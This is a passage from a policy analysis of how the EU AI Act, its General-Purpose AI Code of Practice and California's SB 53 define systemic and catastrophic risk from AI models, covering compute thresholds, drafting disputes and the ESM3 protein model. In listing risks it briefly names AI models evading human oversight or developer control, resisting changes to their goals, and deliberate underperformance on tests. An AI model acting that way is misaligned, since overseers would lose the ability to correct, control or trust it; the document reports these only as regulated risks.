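In the earlier example of the electricity model, a likely billing fault and an unlikely regional blackout had the same expected loss of $1 million a year, so NIST's definition did not separate them. Article 3(65) probably would, because almost any model can get a bill wrong, while writing control software for a whole network may take abilities that only the best models have. But the EU's definition would separate them by the source of the risk rather than its severity. If a weaker model were just as likely to cause the blackout, the blackout would no longer meet the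 definition either, even though it would do the same damage.

The definition's closest equivalent to a minimum probability is the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", which excludes pure speculation, but a developer cannot tell from it whether a 1-in-10,000 chance is large enough to count.

### The examples in Recital 110

The legislators gave examples of systemic risk in Recital 110 of the Act, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. The recital begins with broad effects: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, damage to democratic processes or to public and economic security, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

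It then lists dangers that "international approaches" had identified by 2024. They include deliberate misuse, loss of control, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list also includes bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The last item, a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community", is the only one much like a bank run.

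Much of the EU's list overlaps with the 12 risks in NIST's Generative AI Profile, published the same summer. The EU's list also includes control and self-replication, which have no entry in NIST's, but it omits intellectual property and environmental impacts, which NIST includes.

The examples also count against a strict reading of "specific". Models far behind the frontier produce false and discriminatory content, yet the recital lists such content as a possible systemic risk. Under the reading based on levels, it would qualify only where the best models made the problem markedly worse, for instance by writing falsehoods that more people believed. The recital supports that reading elsewhere by describing systemic risks as increasing "with model capabilities and model reach". Legislators seem to have wanted a narrow definition as well as a wide list of examples, without fully reconciling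 them.

The recital lists other factors that affect the risk but do not appear in Article 3(65), including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it, and how easily users can remove its safeguards.

### How a model comes to count as one "with systemic risk"

The classification rules have applied since August 2, 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. They differ from the Act's rules on "high-risk" AI systems, which depend mainly on use. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) gives the example of a system that evaluates job candidates. The system is high-risk because of how employers use it, whereas the underlying model may pose a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even before anyone builds a product on it.

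Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk in two cases. The first is when the model has high-impact capabilities, as evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The second is when the European Commission decides, on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel, that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact.

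The compute figure is cumulative. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of text, often part of a word). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. But *Recital 111* also counts compute used to improve the model before release, such as for fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If that added another 1.5 × 10^24 operations, the total would be 1.05 × 10^25, and the presumption would apply.

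For the Commission's own decisions, Annex XIII supplies criteria. The 2024 text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, has seven:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- training compute, or a substitute such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
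- results on benchmarks, including autonomy and access to tools
- impact on the internal market through reach
- the number of registered end-users

Reach is the only criterion in the annex with a numerical threshold. The Act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Carey also reports a figure of one million end-users, but the annex contains no such number. The annex also doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what would lead the Commission to conclude that a model has high-impact capabilities.

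One proposal for filling this gap comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission's research centre published in October 2025. They suggest identifying high-impact capabilities through benchmarks that a multidisciplinary group of experts would oversee. They also recommend updating the method every six months and taking precautions against companies that deliberately do badly on the tests. Benchmarks would come closer than compute to measuring what Article 3(64) describes, but someone would still have to show separately that the capabilities they measure are dangerous.

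The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the capability condition or learning that it will. Companies can know before training ends that they will pass the threshold, because they reserve computing capacity well ahead (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 112*). With its notification, the provider may argue that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". If the Commission rejects the argument, the model counts as having systemic risk. If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current.

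The compute presumption partly answers one objection to the definition. Hacker and colleagues warn of a "moving target" because an older model stops being among the most advanced as better ones appear, and so loses its classification under Article 3(64), although it is as dangerous as before. But its training compute doesn't shrink, so a model above 10^25 operations remains under the presumption until the Commission raises the threshold or accepts a rebuttal.

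The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves a gap because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Kierans and colleagues point out that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, including to develop the next ones. Even the most capable model in the world could therefore fall outside the definition of systemic risk, at least until its developer released it.

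### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant to simplify the Act's application. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) revises Article 3's definition of "safety component" and adds two definitions for smaller companies. It does not change Articles 3(64) and 3(65), or Articles 51 to 55. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still has the threshold of 10^25.

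A different amendment deals with the fake nude pictures that Hacker and colleagues cited as a harm from models well behind the frontier. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make such images of identifiable people without their consent, if this is the system's purpose or a foreseeable, reproducible result that its provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent. The ban has no compute threshold, so it covers ordinary models without widening the Act's narrow definition of systemic risk. This approach was reasonable for a harm that legislators could describe in a paragraph, but it would be much harder to apply to one that nobody has seen yet.

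### Do high-impact capabilities suffice?

On its face, Article 51 classifies a model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, without requiring anyone to show that it presents a systemic risk. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it states that a model with such capabilities "should be considered to present systemic risks".

Hacker and colleagues disagree, arguing that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also present a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. Otherwise, they argue, every leading model would qualify, even one whose safeguards made such harm impossible. They concede that the words "any of the following conditions" in Article 51 seem to support the opposite reading, so they base their argument on the purpose and structure of the rules.

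Article 52 supports the argument that high-impact capabilities and systemic risk are different things, because a provider can escape classification by proving that a model with such capabilities presents no systemic risk. But the article makes such cases exceptional and requires the provider to prove them, without the Commission having to prove the risk first.

In practice, the dispute is about whether the Commission must prove that a model poses a systemic risk or the developer must prove that it doesn't. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sends the Commission no argument about its risks. If systemic risk were a second condition, the Commission would have to establish it for each new model before enforcing the heavier duties. If the absence of systemic risk is a defence, the duties apply from the start. The second reading fits the text better because it makes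 Article 3(65) the standard that a rebuttal has to meet, without making the presumption pointless.

Models that are widely used but not advanced are a problem for Hacker and colleagues' interpretation. For example, 40,000 European businesses might use a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, well behind the frontier. Article 51 allows the Commission to designate a model for its "impact", and Annex XIII presumes a high impact at 10,000 business users. But a risk from this model could hardly be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, as Article 3(65) requires. If every designated model had to meet that requirement, the words about impact would have almost no effect. But if the Commission can designate the model anyway, a risk will be labelled systemic under the Act without meeting the Act's own definition. No reading removes this conflict entirely, and only an amendment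 or a court ruling could.

Article 52 does not explain which "specific characteristics" would be enough for a rebuttal. President Biden's 2023 order said that technical safeguards did not take a model outside its definition. The AI Act has no equivalent sentence, so a provider could try to rely on its safeguards. This argument would be weakest for a model that anyone can download, because Recital 110 lists the removal of safeguards among the factors that affect risk.

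### Carey's critique and the case for an open definition

Besides criticizing the drafting, Carey argues that lawmakers did not know what general-purpose models would do and turned that uncertainty into a legal category instead of resolving it. A provider can find out that its model belongs to the category without learning which harms it is supposed to prevent. Carey reports that about 25 models had passed 10^25 operations in 2025, and that 63 had reached 10^24 by December 2024. Moving the threshold by a factor of ten would change how many companies are affected without giving them any more information about the danger.

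Carey adds that the tests are retrospective, because someone has to observe the leading models before deciding which others match them. A model's full capabilities may also become clearer only after its release, according to Recital 111. The science can also change, so a regulator who writes today's understanding of AI into law could make a mistake. Carey gives the example of the EU's fishing rules, which set the mesh size of nets so that small fish would escape. Scientists later questioned catching the large fish, because those left behind were less likely to produce large offspring.

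Carey expects the companies that build the models to supply much of the meaning that the Act leaves open, because they have the technical expertise and took part in drafting the code of practice. Carey predicts that they will favour risks they can measure over harm to fundamental rights, and the code's four named risks largely fit that prediction. Carey also criticises the Act's separation of models from the systems built on them. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model, although much of the harm occurs through the system. The Omnibus has since put most systems under the AI Office when the same company makes both the system and the model. This lets one authority oversee both, but it doesn't extend the systemic-risk duties to systems.

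The Act's own history supports the counterargument that a closed definition would soon have become outdated. The original proposal sorted AI by use, and within two years its categories did not fit ChatGPT, then the most widely discussed AI product in the world. Carey also cites this as a case of rigid categories slowing legislators down. Recital 111 therefore describes the compute threshold as "initial" and calls for adjusting it as algorithms and hardware improve, and Article 51 gives the Commission the power to do so.

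This is a good defence of the threshold but a weaker one of the definition. The Commission can change only non-essential parts of a law in this way, and its powers in Articles 51 and 52 cover the thresholds, the benchmarks and Annex XIII, but not Article 3(65). Carey expected the Commission to use its power often, yet even the threshold was unchanged two years after the Act's adoption. The vagueness of "significant" does not help the law keep up with technology either, because legislators could have set a minimum size of harm and still left the list of possible causes open.

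### Two attempts to give the term content

Researchers began trying to add detail to the definition within months of the Act's adoption. For *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched three databases of academic writing and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened every title and abstract, which left 112 documents. After a closer check, 86 remained for the review.

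The review identified 13 categories of systemic risk in these documents: control, democracy, discrimination, the economy, the environment, fundamental rights, governance, harms to non-humans, information, irreversible change, concentration of power, security, and warfare. It also listed 50 sources of risk, from opaque models to competition between countries. The researchers describe it as a rapid first review, and many of the documents had not been peer reviewed. They did not assess how plausible any of the risks were.

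The taxonomy shows that academics worry about many more large-scale harms than a handful of weapons and cyberattacks, but it is much weaker evidence of what "systemic" means. The search terms came partly from the Act, so some agreement with the Act was built in. They also included "catastrophic", "existential", "structural" and "societal" risk, so papers on topics as different as human extinction and inequality could enter the review without using the word "systemic". The researchers adopted the Act's definition but took it to mean large-scale risks to society, and did not check each category against conditions such as specificity or market impact. For example, they include the suffering of AI systems under harms to non-humans, and it is hard to see how this would meet the condition of impact on the EU market.

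They found that systemic risks are usually cumulative, more like climate change than an explosion. This matters for comparing laws because Article 3(65) does not require an event and so can cover slow harm, which a definition based on deaths in a single incident would exclude.

The other project was a survey, reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Of the 303 experts invited, 76 replied. They rated how far they agreed that each of 27 safety measures would reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They had to assume that the law required each measure, companies carried it out well and a competent regulator oversaw it.

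Under those generous assumptions, support was high. Depending on the risk, 70% to 91% of respondents agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would work, 70% to 86% agreed that risk assessments before release would work, and 62% to 87% agreed that outside audits before release would work. At least 91% considered each measure technically feasible. Only 7.9% of respondents came from industry, compared with 17.2% of those invited, so the people who would have to carry out the measures had little influence on the results. The sample was not random, and even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so small differences between measures mean little.

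The survey cannot show what experts understand by systemic risk, because the researchers chose the four risks from Recital 110 and told respondents that these were systemic. They left out loss of control, although specialists in AI safety were the largest group in the sample. The results do suggest that the term covers quite different problems. For one risk, 84% of experts supported filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but for another only 51% did, a gap too wide to be explained by sampling error alone.

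Support for "intolerable risk thresholds" varied almost as much, from 51% to 78%. These are limits, set by a third party such as a regulator or standards organisation, that would oblige a company to stop. Article 3(65) contains no such limit. A survey about the definition itself would have to ask experts whether the article covers disputed cases, such as bias that is equally bad in old and new models.

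## How the EU turned the definition into four named risks, 2025 to 2026

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, names four systemic risks that every signatory has to assess. Researchers can't test a model for "systemic risk" as Article 3(65) words it, but naming specific risks links the legal term to tests they can run, such as whether a model helps novices handle a pathogen or can break into a computer network.

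The code is voluntary and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the third concerns models with systemic risk. The Commission appointed independent experts to write it, and they took nine months, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission reports on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that it and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. However, the safety and security chapter states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

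### Taking the definition apart

The first appendix of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) breaks Article 3(65) into parts that a provider can check separately. It starts with five types of risk, which match the areas of harm in the article, from public health to society as a whole. The examples for these types are broad and include major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment, concentration of power and sexual images made without consent.

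The appendix then turns the article's conditions on specificity, market impact and spread through the value chain into three "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk. The Act's grammar leaves open whether the condition on spread applies to an impact that comes from reach alone. The appendix settles this for signatories by applying the condition to any impact, but it does not settle what "specific" means.

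Six further characteristics support a finding of systemic risk but aren't required. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities or with its reach, materialise faster than anyone can respond, set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate harm. The code doesn't weight these characteristics or specify how many a risk should have. A slow harm, such as a gradual loss of privacy, could therefore qualify.

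The code also lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies and 13 other factors as possible sources of risk. These include an ability to evade human oversight, a tendency to resist changes to the model's goals and the ease with which users can remove safeguards. Several of these factors appear in Recital 110 but not in Article 3(65), so the code brings them back into the assessment.

Finally, the appendix names the four "specified" risks:

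- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons significantly easier for malicious actors to obtain, or significantly more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
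- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Signatories must treat all four risks as systemic for every model that the chapter covers. A provider cannot drop biological weapons from its assessment by arguing that a pathogen doesn't spread through a value chain, which was one of the difficulties with the Act's wording. The four descriptions contain no figures, though. They use the word "significantly" where California's law uses a number of deaths, and each provider has to decide what the word means.

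### Finding other risks

The four named risks are a minimum, and signatories also have to look for other systemic risks in three steps. A provider first lists the risks that its model might pose under the five types, using information about similar models, past incidents and near misses. It then examines the characteristics and sources of each risk, and finally decides which are systemic.

In the earlier example, an old and a new model both discriminate against women in 8% of comparisons. Discrimination is among the code's examples, so the provider has to consider it. At the second step, however, the provider could conclude that the bias is not specific to the most advanced models, because the old model is just as biased, and stop there. This argument would fail if the new model's figure were 15%.

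The provider has to describe the procedure in a report to the AI Office, so the office can question what the provider left out. The public may learn much less, because signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

Karathanasis (2025), in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity of "systemic risk", for example by accepting that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic. Providers can't do this for the four specified risks, but the code leaves them room to do it for any other risk. The AI Office would then have to argue with them about what Article 3(65) means, much as it would have without the code.

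### Deciding how much risk is acceptable

Once a provider has identified a risk, it has to write scenarios of how the harm could happen, test the model, and estimate the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a range of percentages and a range of losses in euros, but a label such as "moderate" is enough.

The provider then compares the result with acceptance criteria that it has set itself. For the four specified risks, the criteria must be measurable tiers that refer to what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, a provider can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users might get round. If the risk is not acceptable, the provider may not proceed until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. This applies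 to developing and using a model as well as to selling access to it, so it partly covers models that a company keeps for itself.

Suppose a provider sets two risk tiers for biological weapons. A model reaches the first if it raises novices' success rate at a dangerous laboratory step by 3 percentage points, and the second if the increase is 10 points. In a trial with 100 novices in each group, 5 succeed without the model and 10 succeed with it. The measured effect is 5 points, which puts the model in the first tier. But with groups of this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the true effect could be large enough for the second tier. The provider should test more people or apply the safeguards it planned for the second tier.

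The code does not fix the tiers at 3 and 10 points. A competitor could choose 10 and 30, get the same test result and conclude that its model had reached neither tier. The December 2024 draft, *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), would have made this harder. It proposed tiers "on a fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible, and at least one unacceptable tier for every risk, but the final text does not require either.

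Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, doubt that a standards body could soon supply the missing scale. They catalogue risks and safety measures for people drafting standards to copy, but they consider the judgement about acceptable risk the hardest step because it is partly moral. They think a company's engineers or managers should not make that judgement alone. Engineers in older industries can look up a limit in a standard that the legislator has approved, but no such limit exists for general-purpose AI. The code asks companies only to describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed.

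### From six risks to four

The list of compulsory risks became shorter as the drafting went on, and the treatment of discrimination changed most.

| Version | Compulsory risks | Discrimination | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Compulsory | Providers may add them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Compulsory, if illegal and on a large scale | Providers must consider them |
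| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Providers must consider it | Providers must follow a set procedure |

The first reduction mostly regrouped the risks. For example, the automation of AI research had its own entry in the first draft, and the experts moved it into "loss of human oversight" in the second. In the third draft they removed discrimination from the list, a substantive change that set off the main dispute over the code.

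The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, made the most detailed objection in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). It argued that the experts had read the Act too narrowly. On their reading, a model first had to qualify as one with systemic risk, and each risk then had to come from the capabilities that set the best models apart. The second test would exclude harm to fundamental rights that came from a model's wide use, although Article 3(65) names fundamental rights. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that the Act's lead negotiators protested on the same ground in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner.

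CDT also tried to show that discrimination can count as a systemic risk even under the narrow reading. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for today's models, this form of discrimination gets worse with capability, and a provider would have to treat it as specific to the most capable models. The finding covers only one dialect and one kind of prejudice, so it doesn't show that bias in general is a frontier risk, but it does show that a provider can't rule this out without testing.

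The experts made the change because they thought other laws, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act's own rules on systems, dealt with these risks better. CDT replied that each of these has gaps. The Digital Services Act requires a model's developer to assess risks only if the developer also runs a very large platform or search engine. A product can contain a model with systemic risk and still fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category. A company that builds a high-risk product on someone else's model has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through its own design, which may not include a bias in the underlying model. The last point is persuasive, because the model's developer is often the only company able to correct such a bias.

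*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, protested that addressing child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent had become voluntary. CAIDP, a policy group whose members sat on three of the four working groups, complained that the draft was moving away from "the spirit of the EU AI Act".

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues blame pressure from companies. Their evidence is a workshop participant's remark in March 2025 about the need to reduce requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI. The remark suggests concern about the burden on developers, but it doesn't establish that any developer asked for discrimination to be removed.

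The critics got part of what they wanted. The final code no longer describes the wider risks as optional, and it includes discrimination, privacy and both kinds of abusive image among the examples that providers must draw on. If a provider identifies any of these as systemic, it must also set acceptance criteria for that risk, whereas the third draft made tiers optional for everything outside the four named risks. But the provider still decides which of these risks are systemic, and the essential characteristics still include the word "specific".

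### Appeals to international definitions

Both sides could claim international support. Article 56 of the Act requires the code to take international approaches into account, and the experts understood this to include work by standard-setting organisations and national AI safety institutes. One of their tests for including a risk in the second draft was whether major international frameworks recognised it. They named four sources, none of them from NIST or ISO: the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for AI developers, an international scientific report on AI safety, and papers from the UN and the OECD.

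The critics used some of the same sources to ask for a longer list. CDT called the third draft's approach to fundamental rights "an outlier at global level" and pointed out that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 covered privacy. Lazaro Cabrera and two colleagues cited the Hiroshima code, which asks companies to attend to harmful bias and discrimination, and said legislators took Recital 110 from it "intentionally and almost entirely". Caroli, one of those colleagues, worked on the Act in the European Parliament, so this is a first-hand account of the recital's origin.

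These critics did not ask the EU to adopt a definition from NIST or ISO. NIST's Generative AI Profile would have helped them, because its 12 risks include harmful bias and data privacy. ISO's general definition of risk would not have, since it names no harms. A provider following NIST's list would have found it harder to leave out discrimination than one following the third draft. A request to follow international definitions is therefore not necessarily a request for lighter rules, since using NIST's list in this case would have meant assessing more risks.

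In a note in the second draft of the code, the AI Office suggested that the list of systemic risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. Its reason was that the notion of systemic risk "must be interpreted and implemented in a uniform manner across all providers", including those that never sign the code. But the four risks stayed in the code, so they commit only the companies that sign it.

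### Who signed

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small or specialised firms that may never train a model with systemic risk, so the safety chapter affects fewer companies than have signed it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has accepted the four risks but must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

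Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the European Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign still have to show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and can propose their own list of systemic risks. A list without biological weapons or cyberattacks would be hard to defend, since Recital 110 names both, but a company might dispute whether manipulation belongs on it.

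CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter might shape what people expect of frontier developers worldwide. The signatures give this some support, because most of the largest American developers have now promised to assess the same four risks, which no American law required at the time.

Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model and order a recall. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A dispute with a company that hasn't signed the code would test Article 3(65) most directly, because that company hasn't promised to treat the four risks as systemic.

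### What the code takes from standards, and what may replace it

The code borrows much of its procedure from ISO. It defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". Apart from the word "systemic", this is nearly ISO's definition of a risk source, which Gipiškis and colleagues also use. The code also follows ISO's sequence of identifying, analysing and then judging a risk. The experts kept ISO's name for the last stage, "risk evaluation", until the third draft, where they renamed it "systemic risk acceptance determination".

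The Code of Practice takes its meaning of risk from the Act. When the appendix is unclear, signatories have to interpret it using the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk, not ISO's. The Code thus uses a standards body's work for the steps of an assessment and the legislature's for the harms, which also suits the strengths of ISO 31000 and the AI RMF.

Outside bodies can also influence which risks providers consider. When a provider compiles its list of possible risks, it must take into account information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed. The code's example is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which NIST's centre for testing advanced models helped to found. A warning from that network could therefore add a risk to those European signatories consider, without any change to the Act or the code. The EU keeps control over this influence because the AI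 Office chooses which initiatives to endorse.

In the second draft, and again in the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the experts described the code as a bridge until a harmonised standard is adopted. The final chapter says that signatories may also be able to rely on international standards, as far as these cover the same subjects. CEN and CENELEC develop European AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. The European Commission's original request to them, in 2023, covered requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not general-purpose models. In September 2026 the Commission was still directing providers of models with systemic risk to the code.

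A standard might also require less of companies than the code does. In its request, the Commission defined the "state of the art" as consolidated knowledge accepted in the field as good practice, and it excluded research that is still experimental. Gipiškis and colleagues quote this definition and, because of it, mark some of the safety measures in their catalogue as experimental. Samwald and colleagues instead use the phrase to mean the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". Much of the work on testing for loss of control would meet Samwald and colleagues' definition but hardly the Commission's. If a future standard kept the Commission's older definition, a provider could gain a presumption of conformity by using tests that would be out of date under the code.

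By contrast, a standard would face a stricter check on fundamental rights than the code did. CDT notes that Article 41 lets the Commission write its own rules if a standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights concerns. A standard that simply copied the four risks would be open to that objection.

### A protein model and the word "general-purpose"

Biological weapons come first in the code's list, but the list applies only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a model that may not qualify as general-purpose. ESM3 works with proteins instead of ordinary text. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so a biologist can design new proteins and try thousands of variants on a computer. It comes in three sizes, with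 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger two only through an interface with safety filters.

The researchers assess the danger by dividing a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and conclude that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Small gains at several steps can add up. In a hypothetical attack with seven independent steps and a 50% chance of success at each, the whole attack would succeed 0.8% of the time. Raising the chance to 60% at four steps would double that to 1.6%. The researchers' own ratings are also tentative, because they judged each step from ESM3's documentation without running an experiment. They also cite other scientists who think that current biological models are unlikely to add much to the real risk, partly because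 an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

A model can have systemic risk under the Act only if it is a general-purpose model, which requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. ESM3 performs several tasks, but all of them concern proteins. Recital 98 supports classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters and large-scale self-supervised training as general. Annex XIII offers some support too, because it gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs, but that example could equally refer to a chatbot that also reads DNA.

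The Commission took a narrower view in the guidelines it published in July 2025 alongside the code. According to Qureshi and colleagues, the indicative test in paragraph 17 is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission reasoned that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason across more subjects than any other kind of output. It gave models of weather or physical systems as examples that fall outside the definition. The guidelines are not binding and call for case-by-case assessment, but on their wording ESM3 is not a general-purpose model, so none of the duties in Article 55 would apply to it.

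In their 2024 catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues took a broader view, counting a model limited to biology as general-purpose if it could do enough different things within the subject. Three of them also worked on the ESM3 paper, so the two works are not independent support for that reading. They do show that specialists drafting text for standards could read the Act differently in 2024 from how the Commission read it in 2025.

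The paper also appears to contain a mistake that matters for the remedy. It gives the training compute of the smallest ESM3 as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, on 771 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on that many tokens would take only about 6.5 × 10^21. The higher figure fits the 98-billion-parameter version, which would need 4.5 × 10^23 for one pass through the data and about twice that for two. If the figure belongs to that version, the smallest model, which anyone can download, probably fails the compute test as well as the language test.

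Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 under its existing powers. It could revise the guidelines, either by removing the language test or by adding a test for generality within one field. Legislators could amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate models that are not general-purpose. The EU could also use other laws, such as its export controls or the proposed Biotech Act. The researchers prefer combining designation with revised guidelines, since neither needs legislation.

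If the compute figures above are right, removing only the language test would bring in the largest version, which already has safety filters, and leave out the small one that anyone can copy. Even the lower threshold for biological models in President Biden's executive order, 10^23 operations, would have missed the small version. A test based on what a model can do would fit the code's approach better. The amendment to Article 51 would allow one, but the definition in Article 3(65) would also have to change, because it too refers only to general-purpose models.

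## Catastrophic risk in the laws of California and New York, 2025 to 2026

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, sets a numerical threshold for "catastrophic risk", unlike the EU's code of practice. The threshold is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. New York adopted the same definition in March 2026, and Illinois adopted a nearly identical one in July. Both states copied the definition from California's statute instead of referring to a standards body's text.

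### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a company's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm on that scale. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
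- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

A risk is catastrophic only if it meets the requirements for both conduct and scale of harm. If a model escapes its developer's control but could not foreseeably cause harm on that scale, the risk is not catastrophic. However, *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, lists the casualty figure and the three kinds of conduct as if any one of them were enough.

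The list of conduct leaves out most accidents. In the earlier example, faulty control software written by a model blacked out a region. Even if the damage passed $1 billion, the blackout would probably fall outside the definition, because the model made a mistake while doing what its user asked. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a human closely directs, which the EU code's "cyber offence" would include. The EU's fourth named risk, harmful manipulation, has no counterpart in SB 53.

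The statute excludes three sources of risk: lawful activity by the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and information that anyone can find in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. "Foundation model" is the statute's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. Under a separate clause, a fall in share value does not count as property damage, though "property" otherwise includes intangible property.

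The exclusion for public information resembles marginal risk in NIST's drafts on misuse, but its baseline is fixed, so a developer can't excuse dangerous instructions on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot already supplies them.

### Which models and companies

The threshold of 10^26 operations for a frontier model includes operations used in any later fine-tuning, and a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model. The $500 million revenue test for a "large frontier developer" uses revenue from the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model and report critical safety incidents, but the statute's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large frontier developers.

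The definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, so a model that doesn't meet the compute test can't pose a catastrophic risk under it. Hacker and colleagues criticised a similar feature of the EU's AI Act and asked legislators to state their reasons for such limits openly. California's legislators did so in their findings, where they wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also used the term more broadly there than in the definition, conceding that those companies' models "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and might need another law.

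SB 53's whistleblower protections use their own definition of catastrophic risk, with "foundation model" in place of "frontier model". A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though SB 53 does not require the company to assess that danger.

### From "critical harm" to 50 casualties

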